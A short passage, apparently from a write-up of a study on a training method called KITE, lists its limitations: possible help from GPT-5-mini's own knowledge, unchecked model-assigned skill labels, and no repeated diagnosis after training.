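The researchers acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from GPT-5-mini's own knowledge, because it supplies the corrections. Their skill estimates are also rough, because a language model labeled the skills each question needs and no expert checked the labels. They did not repeat the diagnosis after training with KITE, so the higher averages do not show whether performance on algebra and scheduling recovered.
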